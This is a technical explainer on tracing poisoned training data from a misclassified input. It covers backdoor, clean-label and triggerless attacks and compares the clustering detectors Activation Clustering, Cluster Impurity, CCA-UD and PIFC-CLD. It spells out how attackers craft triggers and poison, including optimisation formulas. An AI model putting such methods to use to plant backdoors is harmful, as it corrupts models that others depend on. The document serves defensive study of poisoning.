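# Tracing poisoned training data from a misclassified input by clustering features

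## The traceback problem

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters, relabels or inserts training samples so that the trained machine-learning model makes errors of the attacker's choosing. Traceback starts from one input that the model got wrong and searches for the training samples that caused the mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem for deep neural networks, borrowing from digital forensics, where investigators trace a break-in back to its source. One family of methods clusters the training samples by the network's internal representations of them, then uses the misclassified input to decide which cluster contains the poisoned samples.

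In the standard example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign detector on US road images. They added copies of stop signs to the training data with a small yellow square pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit". The detector did about as well on ordinary images as one trained on clean data (89.3% average accuracy against 90.0%), so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. But it classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the team stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

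Suppose a company deployed that detector and received that photograph after an accident. It has the model and the thousands of training images, and it wants to know which images caused the detector to read a sticker as a speed limit and who supplied them.

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was the contractor who trained the model. Shan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, typically a data supplier, who can change the samples they handle but nothing else in the training process. Traceback needs this weaker attacker because it requires the real training set, which a dishonest trainer would have little reason to hand over.

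### Dirty-label, clean-label and triggerless attacks

The sticker attack is a dirty-label backdoor, meaning the attacker changes both the images and their labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this a "corrupted-label" attack. The yellow square is the trigger, a pattern that makes the backdoored model predict the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. The method has changed little since 2017. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamps a white 3-by-3-pixel square into the corner of randomly chosen images and relabels them all as class 0.

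In a backdoor attack, the misclassified input contains the trigger, because the backdoor does nothing without it. An investigator might notice the trigger, but it may not look like tampering. In one face-recognition attack that Shan and colleagues tested, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses.

Dirty-label attacks can be detected by their wrong labels. Anyone who opens an image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the error. Dao, Doan and Wong note in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that earlier attacks using physical objects as triggers had the same flaw. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a defender can exploit this flaw with little effort. They planted 100 mislabelled images among 50,000, scored every image with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean ones, and inspected those that fitted their labels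 worst. The worst 300 or so included about 20 of the poisoned images, enough to reveal the attack.

A clean-label backdoor uses only images whose labels look correct. Turner and colleagues found that stamping a trigger onto correctly labelled birds is not enough, because the model can already recognise the birds without the trigger, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They therefore made the birds harder for the model to recognise before adding the trigger, though a person still sees a bird. They did this either with small adversarial perturbations or by using a generative model to blend each picture part of the way towards another class. At test time the attacker puts the trigger on a picture of something else and the model classifies it as a bird, so the misclassified input again carries a trigger. The attacker can use a fainter version of the pattern in training than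 at test time, so a trigger plainly visible in the misclassified input may be hard to find by eye in the training set.

A triggerless attack leaves the test input alone. The attacker picks one particular image in advance and arranges for the model to get that image wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built each poisoned sample $p$ by solving

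$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

Here $t$ is the chosen test image, $b$ is an ordinary image from the target class, and $f(x)$ is the network's internal representation of $x$. The second term keeps $p$ looking like $b$, so that an honest labeller gives it $b$'s label, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strictly. The first term pulls $p$ towards $t$ in the network's internal space. When the model trains on $p$, its decision boundary shifts to take $p$ into the target class, and $t$, which lies right beside it, can come along. (Much of the literature calls $t$ "the target", which invites confusion with the target class.)

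Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of dogs and fish. When they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, one poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials. The attack took about 50 poisoned images when they retrained every layer, and even then it succeeded at most 60% of the time.

The misclassified input here is an unmodified photograph, and on its own, the error looks like any other classifier mistake. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) treat the use of an unmodified input as the main difference between triggerless and backdoor attacks. A backdoor also affects every image with the trigger, while a triggerless attack usually affects one image, but they regard that difference as a convention in the literature rather than a necessity.

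How normal a clean-label sample looks depends on how much change the attacker allows. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced published attacks, some of the resulting images were badly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable. People often miss subtler changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those that altered the image but kept the label.

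In all three attacks, the poisoned samples usually carry the same label as the wrong prediction. A dirty-label attacker relabels samples as the target class, while a clean-label or triggerless attacker starts with images that already belong to it. Methods that cluster features therefore use the training samples of the predicted class as their candidate pool, the set they examine for poison. This helps a good deal because poison can make up a much larger share of one class than of the whole training set, a distinction Guo and colleagues draw. For example, 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 with ten equal classes make up 1% of the data, but 10% of the target class if they are all in it.

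The shortcut doesn't work for every attack. Gu and colleagues also poisoned a handwritten-digit classifier so that, when the trigger was present, it classified each digit as the next one up. The poison for that attack is spread across all ten classes, so searching only the predicted class would miss most of it.

### What the investigator holds

Shan and colleagues assume that the model's owner, or a third party the owner trusts, carries out the traceback. This investigator has the trained model, the complete training data and the means to train on it, the exact misclassified input, and the wrong label the model gave it. The investigator does not know the type of attack or the number of poisoned samples. The task is limited to one observed error, so finding an unrelated backdoor that someone else planted in the same model is a separate task. Speed matters less than it would for a system that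 detects attacks as they happen.

Clustering by features uses only part of this access. It requires running the network over the candidate pool, but no retraining. It also requires the training data, which is not always available. In private collaborative learning, participants keep their data to themselves, and *UTrace* (2024) lists the absence of that data among the obstacles to traceback. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that poisoning forensics for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model, typically relies on gradients stored during training, and that code-completion models have no such record.

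Someone who screens training data before any attack has far less information. In Han and colleagues' set-up, the defender sees only the possibly poisoned dataset, and does not know which input the attacker is targeting, which wrong label the attacker wants, how many samples are poisoned or what kind of attack produced them. The defender has to suspect every class, even in the common case where nothing is wrong. Han and colleagues partly compensate by giving the defender a small set of samples that an expert has already verified as clean or poisoned. In traceback, the misclassified input and its wrong label narrow the search in a similar way.

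Traceback can begin only after an attack has succeeded once and somebody has noticed. That makes it a poor substitute for screening, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as an additional layer of defence. But screening can miss attacks too. Shan and colleagues give the example of an intruder who breaks into the server after the data has passed inspection but before training begins.

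An investigator also has to consider whether poisoning was involved. Classifiers make mistakes without being attacked, and an attacker can fool a cleanly trained model by perturbing the test input, which leaves no trace in the training set. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but it lists real cases. In one, someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal to cause misclassification. Poisoning is harder to recognize in a triggerless attack because nothing about the input looks suspicious.

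### Features, clusters and two assumptions

The features of an input are the numbers a network computes for it shortly before assigning a class, usually the activations of the penultimate layer. Each image in the dog-and-fish experiment had 2,048 features. Two images that differ in almost every pixel can have similar features if the network processes them in a similar way, so features are more useful than raw pixels for finding samples that had a similar effect on the model.

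To divide the candidate pool into groups, these methods commonly use k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm begins with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every feature vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final means are the centroids. Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, write $\phi(x)$ for the features of $x$, so that the centroid of a cluster $G_j$ is

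$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{|G_j|} \sum_{i \in G_j} \phi(x_i),$$

and the misclassified input $x_t$ lies at a distance $\|\phi(x_t) - \mu_j\|_2$ from it.

In an invented example, each sample has two features. Four samples at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) form a cluster with its centroid at (1.5, 1.5), and two samples at (6, 5) and (6, 7) form another with its centroid at (6, 6). A misclassified input at (5, 6) is 1 unit from the second centroid and about 5.7 units from the first. A method that attributes the error to the nearer cluster would flag the two samples in the second cluster.

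With $k = 2$, the algorithm splits any ordinary pool in two, whether or not it is poisoned. It might divide a clean class of birds into birds in flight and birds on the ground, and one half would still be nearer to the misclassified input. Identifying the nearer half as poisoned is therefore meaningful only if two assumptions hold.

Tracing by clustering features assumes that poisoned and clean samples of the target class separate in feature space. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) gives the usual argument, which is that a clean sample and a poisoned one may receive the same prediction through different internal activations. The network responds to meaningful content in the clean sample and to a spurious pattern in the poisoned one. Gu and colleagues saw something like this in their sign detector, where certain neurons fired only when the trigger was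 present.

The other assumption is that the misclassified input lies nearer to the poisoned samples than to the clean ones. For triggerless attacks like the one Shafahi and colleagues devised, this follows from how the attacker makes the poison, since the first term of their formula minimises the distance between the poison and the input. Abomakhleb and colleagues make the assumption for the same reason. The reasoning is looser for backdoors. The misclassified input and the poisoned samples share a trigger, so they should also share whatever the trigger contributes to the features.

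The assumptions can fail separately, with different results. If poisoned and clean samples do not separate in feature space, both clusters are mixtures and the method flags some of each. If they separate well but the misclassified input lies nearer the clean cluster, the method flags all the clean samples and none of the poisoned ones, so good separation does not prove that the flagged samples are poisoned.

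### Counting true and false accusations

Researchers score a traceback method by planting the poison themselves and comparing the accused samples with the true list. Let $TP$ be the number of poisoned samples that the method accuses, $FP$ the number of clean samples it accuses, and $FN$ the number of poisoned samples it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

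For example, a target class might have 5,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. If a method flags 120 images, of which 90 are poisoned and 30 are clean, its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 82%.

Wrongly flagging 30 clean images does almost no harm if the owner only wants to delete the flagged images and retrain, because the class still has thousands of clean images. The errors matter a great deal if the owner wants to use the results to cancel a contract or go to court, so Shan and colleagues make high precision their first requirement. They also want high recall, since several parties may have planted the poison together, and a method that misses part of it may fail to identify one of them.

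High precision is hard to reach because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones. In the example, a method that finds all 100 poisoned images but also wrongly flags 2% of the 4,900 clean ones produces 98 false positives, so its precision is only about 50%. If these errors are randomly distributed among the clean images, an honest firm that supplied 60% of those images can expect about 60% of the false positives, and may look worse than the small supplier who planted the poison.

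Identifying who supplied the poisoned samples is a further step. *UTrace* distinguishes methods that trace an error to samples from those that trace it to users, and the owner can't identify the suppliers from a list of accused images without reliable records of where each image came from. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker may use a "false flag" attack, crafting a misclassification so that the traceback points to an innocent provider. There is a related difficulty in *Lime* (2014), a scheme for identifying who leaked a document: once false accusations are possible, every guilty party can claim to be the victim of one. Shan and colleagues therefore want provenance records before anyone assigns blame, and a person to confirm the finding before any lasting decision.

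## Activation Clustering: splitting a class without a misclassified input

Clustering the samples of one class by their features began as a way to screen training data without a misclassified input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) describes its method as the first that could find backdoor poison without any data known to be clean. The model's owner runs it on every class after training, possibly before anything has gone wrong, and has only the features to determine whether a class contains poison and which samples are poisoned.

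### From activations to two clusters

The owner trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training sample through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues got better results from this layer alone than when they included earlier ones, which respond to low-level details of the image. The owner then groups these features by label. (The pseudocode in the paper groups them by the model's prediction instead, but the two groupings nearly coincide once the model has fitted its training data, poison included.)

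Chen and colleagues next reduced the dimension of the activations, because k-means relies on distances, and near and far points become hard to tell apart in a space with very many dimensions. They used independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary independently, and kept 10 components. Six or fourteen worked about as well. They then ran k-means with $k = 2$ on each class separately, having found it faster and more accurate than the other clustering algorithms they tried.

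They argue that poison should form its own cluster because a relabelled sample still resembles the class it came from. The network has to distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs, so a stop sign with a sticker keeps many of its stop-sign features even when its label is "speed limit". Training does not similarly require the network to distinguish subtypes within a class. To test this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted triggered 4s, 5s and 6s in it. The poisoned digits lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. The method's F1 was 99.7%.

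This explanation depends on the poison coming from another class, so it gives less reason to expect a separate cluster in a clean-label or triggerless attack, where a poisoned image labeled "bird" does show a bird. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* found that Activation Clustering could not isolate triggerless poison in code-generation models.

### Deciding which cluster holds the poison

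K-means splits clean classes too, so the owner needs a way to tell a poisoned cluster from a clean one. In the test that Chen and colleagues trust most, the owner removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed samples. If the model assigns $\ell$ of them to their labelled class and $m$ to the most common other class, the ratio $\ell/m$ should be high for clean samples and low for poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 1. For example, the new model should classify a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, which also reveals the class the attacker took it from.

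Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. So if the owner believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, any cluster with less than 20% of the class is suspect.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For a sample whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, the score is

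$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the average over the class is near 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they run into each other. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average exceeds a cut-off somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and then blaming the smaller cluster.

Their main experiments used the retraining test. On MNIST, they used Gu and colleagues' next-digit-up attack, with a few inverted corner pixels as the trigger. The method reached an average F1 of 99.96% with 10% poison and did nearly as well at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% gave an F1 of only 15.8%, so nearly all of the success came from using the network's features. The method made no errors on traffic signs with a Post-it-like trigger at 15% and 33% poison. It also made none on film reviews, where the team added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive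 reviews and labelled them negative, so that they made up about a tenth of the negative class. A person could easily confirm that result because the most prominent words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the signature.

These scores come from attacks that poisoned at least a tenth of a class with crude triggers and wrong labels. The team also compared the three tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Retraining separated the two versions by a wide margin, with ratios of at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for the clean ones.

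The tests that need less computation came much closer to failing. A poisoned class of warning signs split 29/71, while two clean digit classes split 30/70, so only a size cut-off between 29% and 30% would have classified all three correctly. The silhouette score of the warning-sign class was 0.09 whether or not it contained poison.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, call retraining impractical when there are many classes, because each suspect cluster requires another training run. Retraining also relies on wrong labels to reveal poison, so a clean-label sample could pass if the new model still recognises the bird under the trigger.

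### Why size is weak evidence

The size rule is still used. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements Activation Clustering in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, where the "smaller" option marks the cluster with fewer samples as poisonous. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) also treats the smaller cluster in each class as suspicious. Without a minimum standard for suspicion, such a rule flags part of every class, including nearly half of a clean class that splits almost evenly.

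Adding a cut-off creates a different problem, because the poison may not be a small part of the class. Suppose a dataset has $N$ samples, of which the target class originally holds a fraction $q$. An attacker takes $pN$ samples from other classes, adds a trigger and relabels them. The target class now has $(q+p)N$ samples, so the poisoned share of it is

$$\frac{pN}{(q+p)N} = \frac{p}{q+p}.$$

With ten equal classes, $q$ is 10%. Poisoning 1% of the dataset then makes 9% of the target class poisoned, poisoning 5% makes it 33%, and poisoning 10% makes it 50%. Beyond that point the clean samples are the minority, and a rule that blames the smaller cluster accuses them. In general the poison is the smaller group only while $p < q$. With 100 equal classes, an attacker crosses that line by poisoning just over 1% of the data. (In a clean-label attack, where the class does not grow, the share is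 simply $p/q$.)

Tamang (2026) ran into this problem in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a study aimed at healthcare imaging. It used small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten equal classes. The attack put a bright 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of images and relabelled them. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it made up at most 35% of its class, a limit meant to avoid flagging clean classes that split more evenly.

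On CIFAR-10 the method caught 91.6% of the poisoned images when they were 1% of the dataset and 96.0% when they were 5%. At 10% it flagged no images in any class in any of five training runs, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. By the formula, 5% poison makes up 33% of the target class, just under the guard, while 10% makes up 50%. On the X-rays, the method still worked at the 10% rate. The target class was 25.8% of the data before poisoning, so poison made up only 28.0% of the class afterwards, and the method caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images with no false positives.

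Tamang does not present the guard as the confirmed cause of the failure, because it discarded the clusters before anyone could check whether k-means had separated the poison correctly. The study combined clustering with spectral signatures, which score samples by how far they lie along the main direction of variation in their class. These scores use no size guard, yet they were barely better than chance in the same runs, so something else may also have gone wrong. The combined score averages the two signals, so it failed as well.

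The method also raised false alarms in two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, flagging 1,731 images (3.46% of the dataset) in one and 1,499 (3.00%) in the other. Tamang has no confirmed explanation but suggests that some networks may learn visual subgroups within a class. The counts fit that idea, since each class has 5,000 images and a single class splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other would produce them. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean digit classes split 30/70. Lowering the guard threshold to 25% would prevent such alarms, but it would also have missed all the poison in the X-rays if the clusters there matched the true groups, as they seem to have.

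Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) tested Activation Clustering more systematically in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, varying the poisoned share of one MNIST class. They measured recall at a cut-off set using clean data, and the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on any one cut-off. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

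| Poisoned share of the class | AUC | Recall at the chosen cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% |

The method works well only in the middle of this range. At 35.9% the clusters separate almost perfectly, but the poisoned one is too big to fall under the cut-off. At 55% the ranking is almost exactly reversed, because the clean samples form the smaller cluster. The failures at the top of the table occur because k-means separates groups of very unequal size poorly, so a small amount of poison may never get its own cluster. The share at which these failures begin seems to vary with the data and the network, since Tamang caught over 90% of the poison at a share of about 9%.

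### Cluster Impurity

Xiang and colleagues proposed a method called Cluster Impurity that does not use size at all. It also drops the requirement that every class have exactly two clusters. For each class, the owner fits a Gaussian mixture model to the features, which describes them as a combination of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the number of clouds. For a model with $r$ adjustable parameters, fitted to $n$ samples with likelihood $L$, it is

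$$\text{BIC} = r \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

and the owner keeps the model with the lowest value. An extra cloud always allows a closer fit, but it adds parameters, so it survives only if the fit improves enough to pay for them. A varied clean class can then occupy several clusters, and so can poison taken from several source classes.

To decide which clusters are poisoned, the owner blurs each image in a cluster slightly and classifies the images again. Blurring rarely changes the prediction for a clean image, but if it destroys the trigger in a poisoned image, the prediction should revert to the image's original class. A cluster where many predictions change gets a high impurity score, and the owner flags it if the score passes a threshold.

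The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that altered one pixel. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that the attacker added 1,000 altered airplane images to the training set under the label "bird". In one such test, BIC produced 18 clusters across the ten classes, and only one had a high impurity score. Across six trigger strengths, the method found 96.2% to 98.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the clean ones.

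Xiang and colleagues favored Activation Clustering in their comparison by specifying which class was poisoned and always choosing the cluster with more poison. It found between 62.2% and 85.1% of the poisoned images. At the strongest setting, the chosen cluster contained about 850 poisoned airplanes and 1,800 clean birds, a precision of about 32%. The split itself caused this error, so no rule for choosing between the two clusters could have corrected it.

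The blurring test works only if blurring can remove the trigger and the label is wrong without it. When Guo and colleagues used a gradual change in brightness across the whole image as the trigger, Cluster Impurity's AUC on MNIST fell from 0.964 to 0.178. For a clean-label attack, the AUC was 0.488, about the same as guessing, because the labels are still correct after blurring.

The clustering step can also fail. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) report that BIC always selects a single cluster when the features have too many dimensions, even for a poisoned class. They also consider it a weakness that both Cluster Impurity and Activation Clustering need a threshold suited to the data.

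### CCA-UD

Guo and colleagues designed CCA-UD to handle both small and large amounts of poison. They first reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. Then they apply DBSCAN, which builds clusters from dense regions. It links nearby points into a cluster if each has at least 20 points, including itself, within a distance of 0.8. DBSCAN therefore determines the number of clusters itself and does not favour clusters of similar size. CCA-UD treats points outside the dense regions as poisoned, though there are usually few of them.

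The test for poison is to see whether whatever is unusual about a cluster can cause misclassifications elsewhere. For this the owner needs a small set of verified clean samples from every class, which Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity do without. Returning to the full features $\phi(x)$, the owner takes the centroid $\mu_j$ of a suspect cluster in class $c$ and subtracts $\mu_c$, the average features of the verified samples in that class:

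$$\beta_j = \mu_j - \mu_c .$$

The owner then adds $\beta_j$ to the features of each verified sample from the other classes and passes the result through the final layers of the network, written here as $g$. With $V$ as the set of those samples, the fraction that the network now assigns to class $c$ is

$$M_j = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} \mathbb{1}\big\{\, g\big(\max(0,\, \phi(x)+\beta_j)\big) = c \,\big\}.$$

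Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the altered features within the range the network can produce. If $M_j$ is above a threshold, the owner treats the whole cluster as poisoned.

In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned cluster contains birds with triggers, and subtracting the average bird's features leaves mostly the trigger. Adding that difference to the features of a truck should make the network predict "bird", because the backdoor links the trigger to that class. In a dirty-label attack, the difference also contains traces of the source class, but the trigger should still dominate the prediction. A cluster of clean birds in flight differs from the average bird only in ordinary ways, and adding that difference to a truck's features should not make the network predict "bird". A clean class can therefore split into several clusters without being flagged as poisoned.

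On the MNIST attack in the table, CCA-UD found 90.8% of the poisoned samples when they made up 2.5% of the class, and at least 98.9% at every larger share, including 55%. It also did well on clean-label backdoors and on face recognition, where the images within a class vary more. However, at the setting used on MNIST, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean samples in the poisoned class. At the 2.5% share, a class with 6,000 clean digits has about 154 poisoned ones. CCA-UD would flag roughly 140 of the poisoned digits and 306 of the clean ones, so about 31% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

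These experiments all involve backdoors. A triggerless attack usually affects only one image, so there is no reason to expect the unusual part of its poison to make the model misclassify trucks or cats too. CCA-UD's test could therefore miss a poisoned cluster even if DBSCAN had isolated it perfectly.

### What a misclassified input adds

Screening methods have to rely on the assumption that poison is a minority of its class, loses its effect when blurred, or causes errors in many other samples, and each of these assumptions fails for some attacks. The misclassified input is evidence about the specific attack that happened. In Tamang's half-poisoned CIFAR-10 class, even if k-means had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly, the two clusters would be equal in size, so counting could not show which was poisoned. But the misclassified photograph should still lie nearer the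 poisoned cluster, whether the poison is 9% of the class or 55%.

Searching only the predicted class also prevents false alarms from subgroups in the other nine classes. But it does not fix a bad split, such as the one that put 1,800 clean bird images in the same cluster as the poisoned airplane images.

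## PIFC-CLD: choosing the cluster nearest the misclassified image

PIFC-CLD uses the misclassified image to decide which of two clusters contains the poison, instead of comparing their sizes as Activation Clustering does. The name is short for "poison image traceback via feature clustering", with a suffix for clean-label attacks. Abomakhleb and colleagues published the method in February 2026 and tested it against Bullseye Polytope, a triggerless attack. There is a good geometric reason to expect the method to work against this attack, but the published evidence is weaker, because the paper gives two opposite rules for choosing the cluster and several of its figures conflict.

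### The algorithm

The investigator starts with the misclassified image $x_t$ and the wrong class $c$ that the model assigned to it. The candidate pool is every training image labelled $c$. If the model classified a photograph of a frog as a ship, the pool contains all the training images labelled "ship".

The investigator runs the pool and the misclassified image through the network and records their penultimate features, $\phi(x_i)$ and $\phi(x_t)$. K-means with two clusters then divides the pool into $G_1$ and $G_2$, with centroids $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The distances from the misclassified image to the two centroids are

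$$d_1 = \|\phi(x_t) - \mu_1\|_2, \qquad d_2 = \|\phi(x_t) - \mu_2\|_2 .$$

The method compares $d_1$ with $d_2$ and flags every image in one of the clusters. It outputs the flagged images' positions in the training set, so the owner can find the images, delete them and retrain.

The method uses class labels to select the pool, so a poisoned sample with any label other than $c$ never enters the comparison. Abomakhleb and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as independent of class labels. It is in one respect, since it does not count the labels of neighbouring samples, whereas some other defences do.

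### How Bullseye Polytope places its poison

Bullseye Polytope developed from the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which moves the features of each poisoned image towards those of the chosen test image. That attack tends to fail when the attacker does not know the victim's network, because two images with nearly identical features in one network may have very different features in another. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues proposed Convex Polytope, an attack that instead surrounds the test image's features with those of poisoned images.

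Their attack relies on a property of linear classifiers, such as the final layer of a typical image network. Suppose the classifier prefers "ship" to "frog" whenever $w \cdot f + b > 0$, where $f$ is the image's feature vector. If that is true of the poisoned images' features $f_1, \dots, f_n$, it is also true of any weighted average of them, with non-negative weights $a_j$ that add up to 1:

$$w \cdot \sum_j a_j f_j + b = \sum_j a_j \,(w \cdot f_j + b) > 0 .$$

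The possible weighted averages of the poisoned images fill a polytope with those images as its corners. Once the classifier learns to label all the poisoned images as ships, it must also label anything inside the polytope as a ship, including the frog.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a weakness in this design. Convex Polytope has no reason to continue once the frog is just inside the boundary, and a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can put it outside again. Their own attack aims for the centre. The attacker trains $m$ substitute networks, with feature functions $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(m)}$, to stand in for the victim's network. Starting from $n$ ordinary images $b_j$ of the target class, the attacker looks for poisoned versions $p_j$ that minimise

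$$\frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi^{(i)}(p_j) \big\|^2}{\big\| \phi^{(i)}(x_t) \big\|^2} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \| p_j - b_j \|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } j .$$

The constraint means that no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$, which keeps the ships looking like ships.

The average $\frac{1}{n} \sum_j \phi(p_j)$ is the centroid of the poisoned images. If k-means puts exactly those images in $G_2$, the average is $\mu_2$, and its distance from the frog's features is $d_2$. In that case, the attacker has minimised the same distance that PIFC-CLD later measures.

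This is also a reason to expect the poison to separate from the clean ships. The test image is a frog, so its features should lie among those of other frogs, and ships whose features surround it should be unusual for ships. In one of the experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues, the victim's network assigned about 16% of the poisoned images to a class other than their label. When the attack failed, the network had often assigned a few of them to the test image's true class.

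However, the formula constrains only the average position of the poison. Four poisoned images at the corners of a large square centred on the frog would satisfy it, even though none is close to the frog. K-means could then group some of them with the clean ships.

The attacker also minimises the distance in the substitute networks, while the investigator measures it in the victim's network, where it can differ considerably. When the substitutes shared no training images with the victim's network, the attack succeeded only 20–25% of the time. The difference matters less for traceback than for the attacker, because an investigation starts only after an attack has succeeded, which suggests that the poison ended up roughly where the attacker wanted it.

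Bullseye Polytope was designed for transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network trained on one dataset and adapts it using a smaller one. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues adapted networks using 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, and altered five of the ship images to make the network misclassify a particular frog image. When the victim retrained only the final layer, a shortened version of the attack succeeded in 42.5% of trials with five altered images and 57.75% with ten. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92% in both cases.

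### Two opposite rules

The introduction to the PIFC-CLD paper identifies the nearer cluster as the poisoned one. Its Equation 9 has the same rule:

$$\text{poisoned cluster} = \begin{cases} G_1 & \text{if } d_1 < d_2, \\ G_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The pseudocode in Algorithm 1 has the opposite rule. It returns $G_1$ if $d_1 > d_2$ and $G_2$ otherwise. Since $d_1$ is the distance to $G_1$, this selects the farther cluster. The text of Section 3.7 contains the same reversal. Abomakhleb and colleagues first state that poisoned samples lie closer to the misclassified image. They then note that $G_2$ is the closer cluster when $d_1 > d_2$, but conclude that the poison is in $G_1$.

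An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose each image has two features. The target class contains four clean images at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and three poisoned ones at (5, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 5). The misclassified image is at (5, 4.5). If k-means separates the two groups, their centroids are

$$\mu_1 = (0.5,\; 0.5), \qquad \mu_2 = \left(\tfrac{16}{3},\; \tfrac{16}{3}\right) \approx (5.33,\; 5.33),$$

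and the distances are

$$d_1 = \sqrt{4.5^2 + 4^2} \approx 6.0, \qquad d_2 \approx \sqrt{0.33^2 + 0.83^2} \approx 0.9 .$$

Equation 9 selects $G_2$ and flags only the three poisoned images, so its precision and recall are both 100%. Algorithm 1 selects $G_1$ and flags the four clean images, so both scores are zero. Swapping the names of the clusters does not change this, because Algorithm 1 still selects whichever cluster is farther away.

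The experiments almost certainly used the nearer rule. If Bullseye Polytope placed the poison where it is meant to, the farther rule could not have produced precision near the paper's 99%. Most likely, someone reversed the inequality when writing the pseudocode and then repeated the error in the text. But an owner who implemented Algorithm 1 as printed would delete the clean ships and retrain on the poisoned ones.

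### The whole class or only the nearest images

The equations and the pseudocode also disagree about which images to cluster. Algorithm 1 clusters every training image labelled $c$. The equations add a step first, in which the investigator computes the distance from the misclassified image to each image in the class,

$$d_i = \|\phi(x_t) - \phi(x_i)\|_2 ,$$

and keeps only the $k$ nearest. K-means then divides those $k$ images into two clusters. (The paper uses $k$ both for this number and for the number of clusters, which is always two. From here on, $k$ means the number of neighbours.) The experiments vary $k$ between 20 and 70, so they presumably follow the equations.

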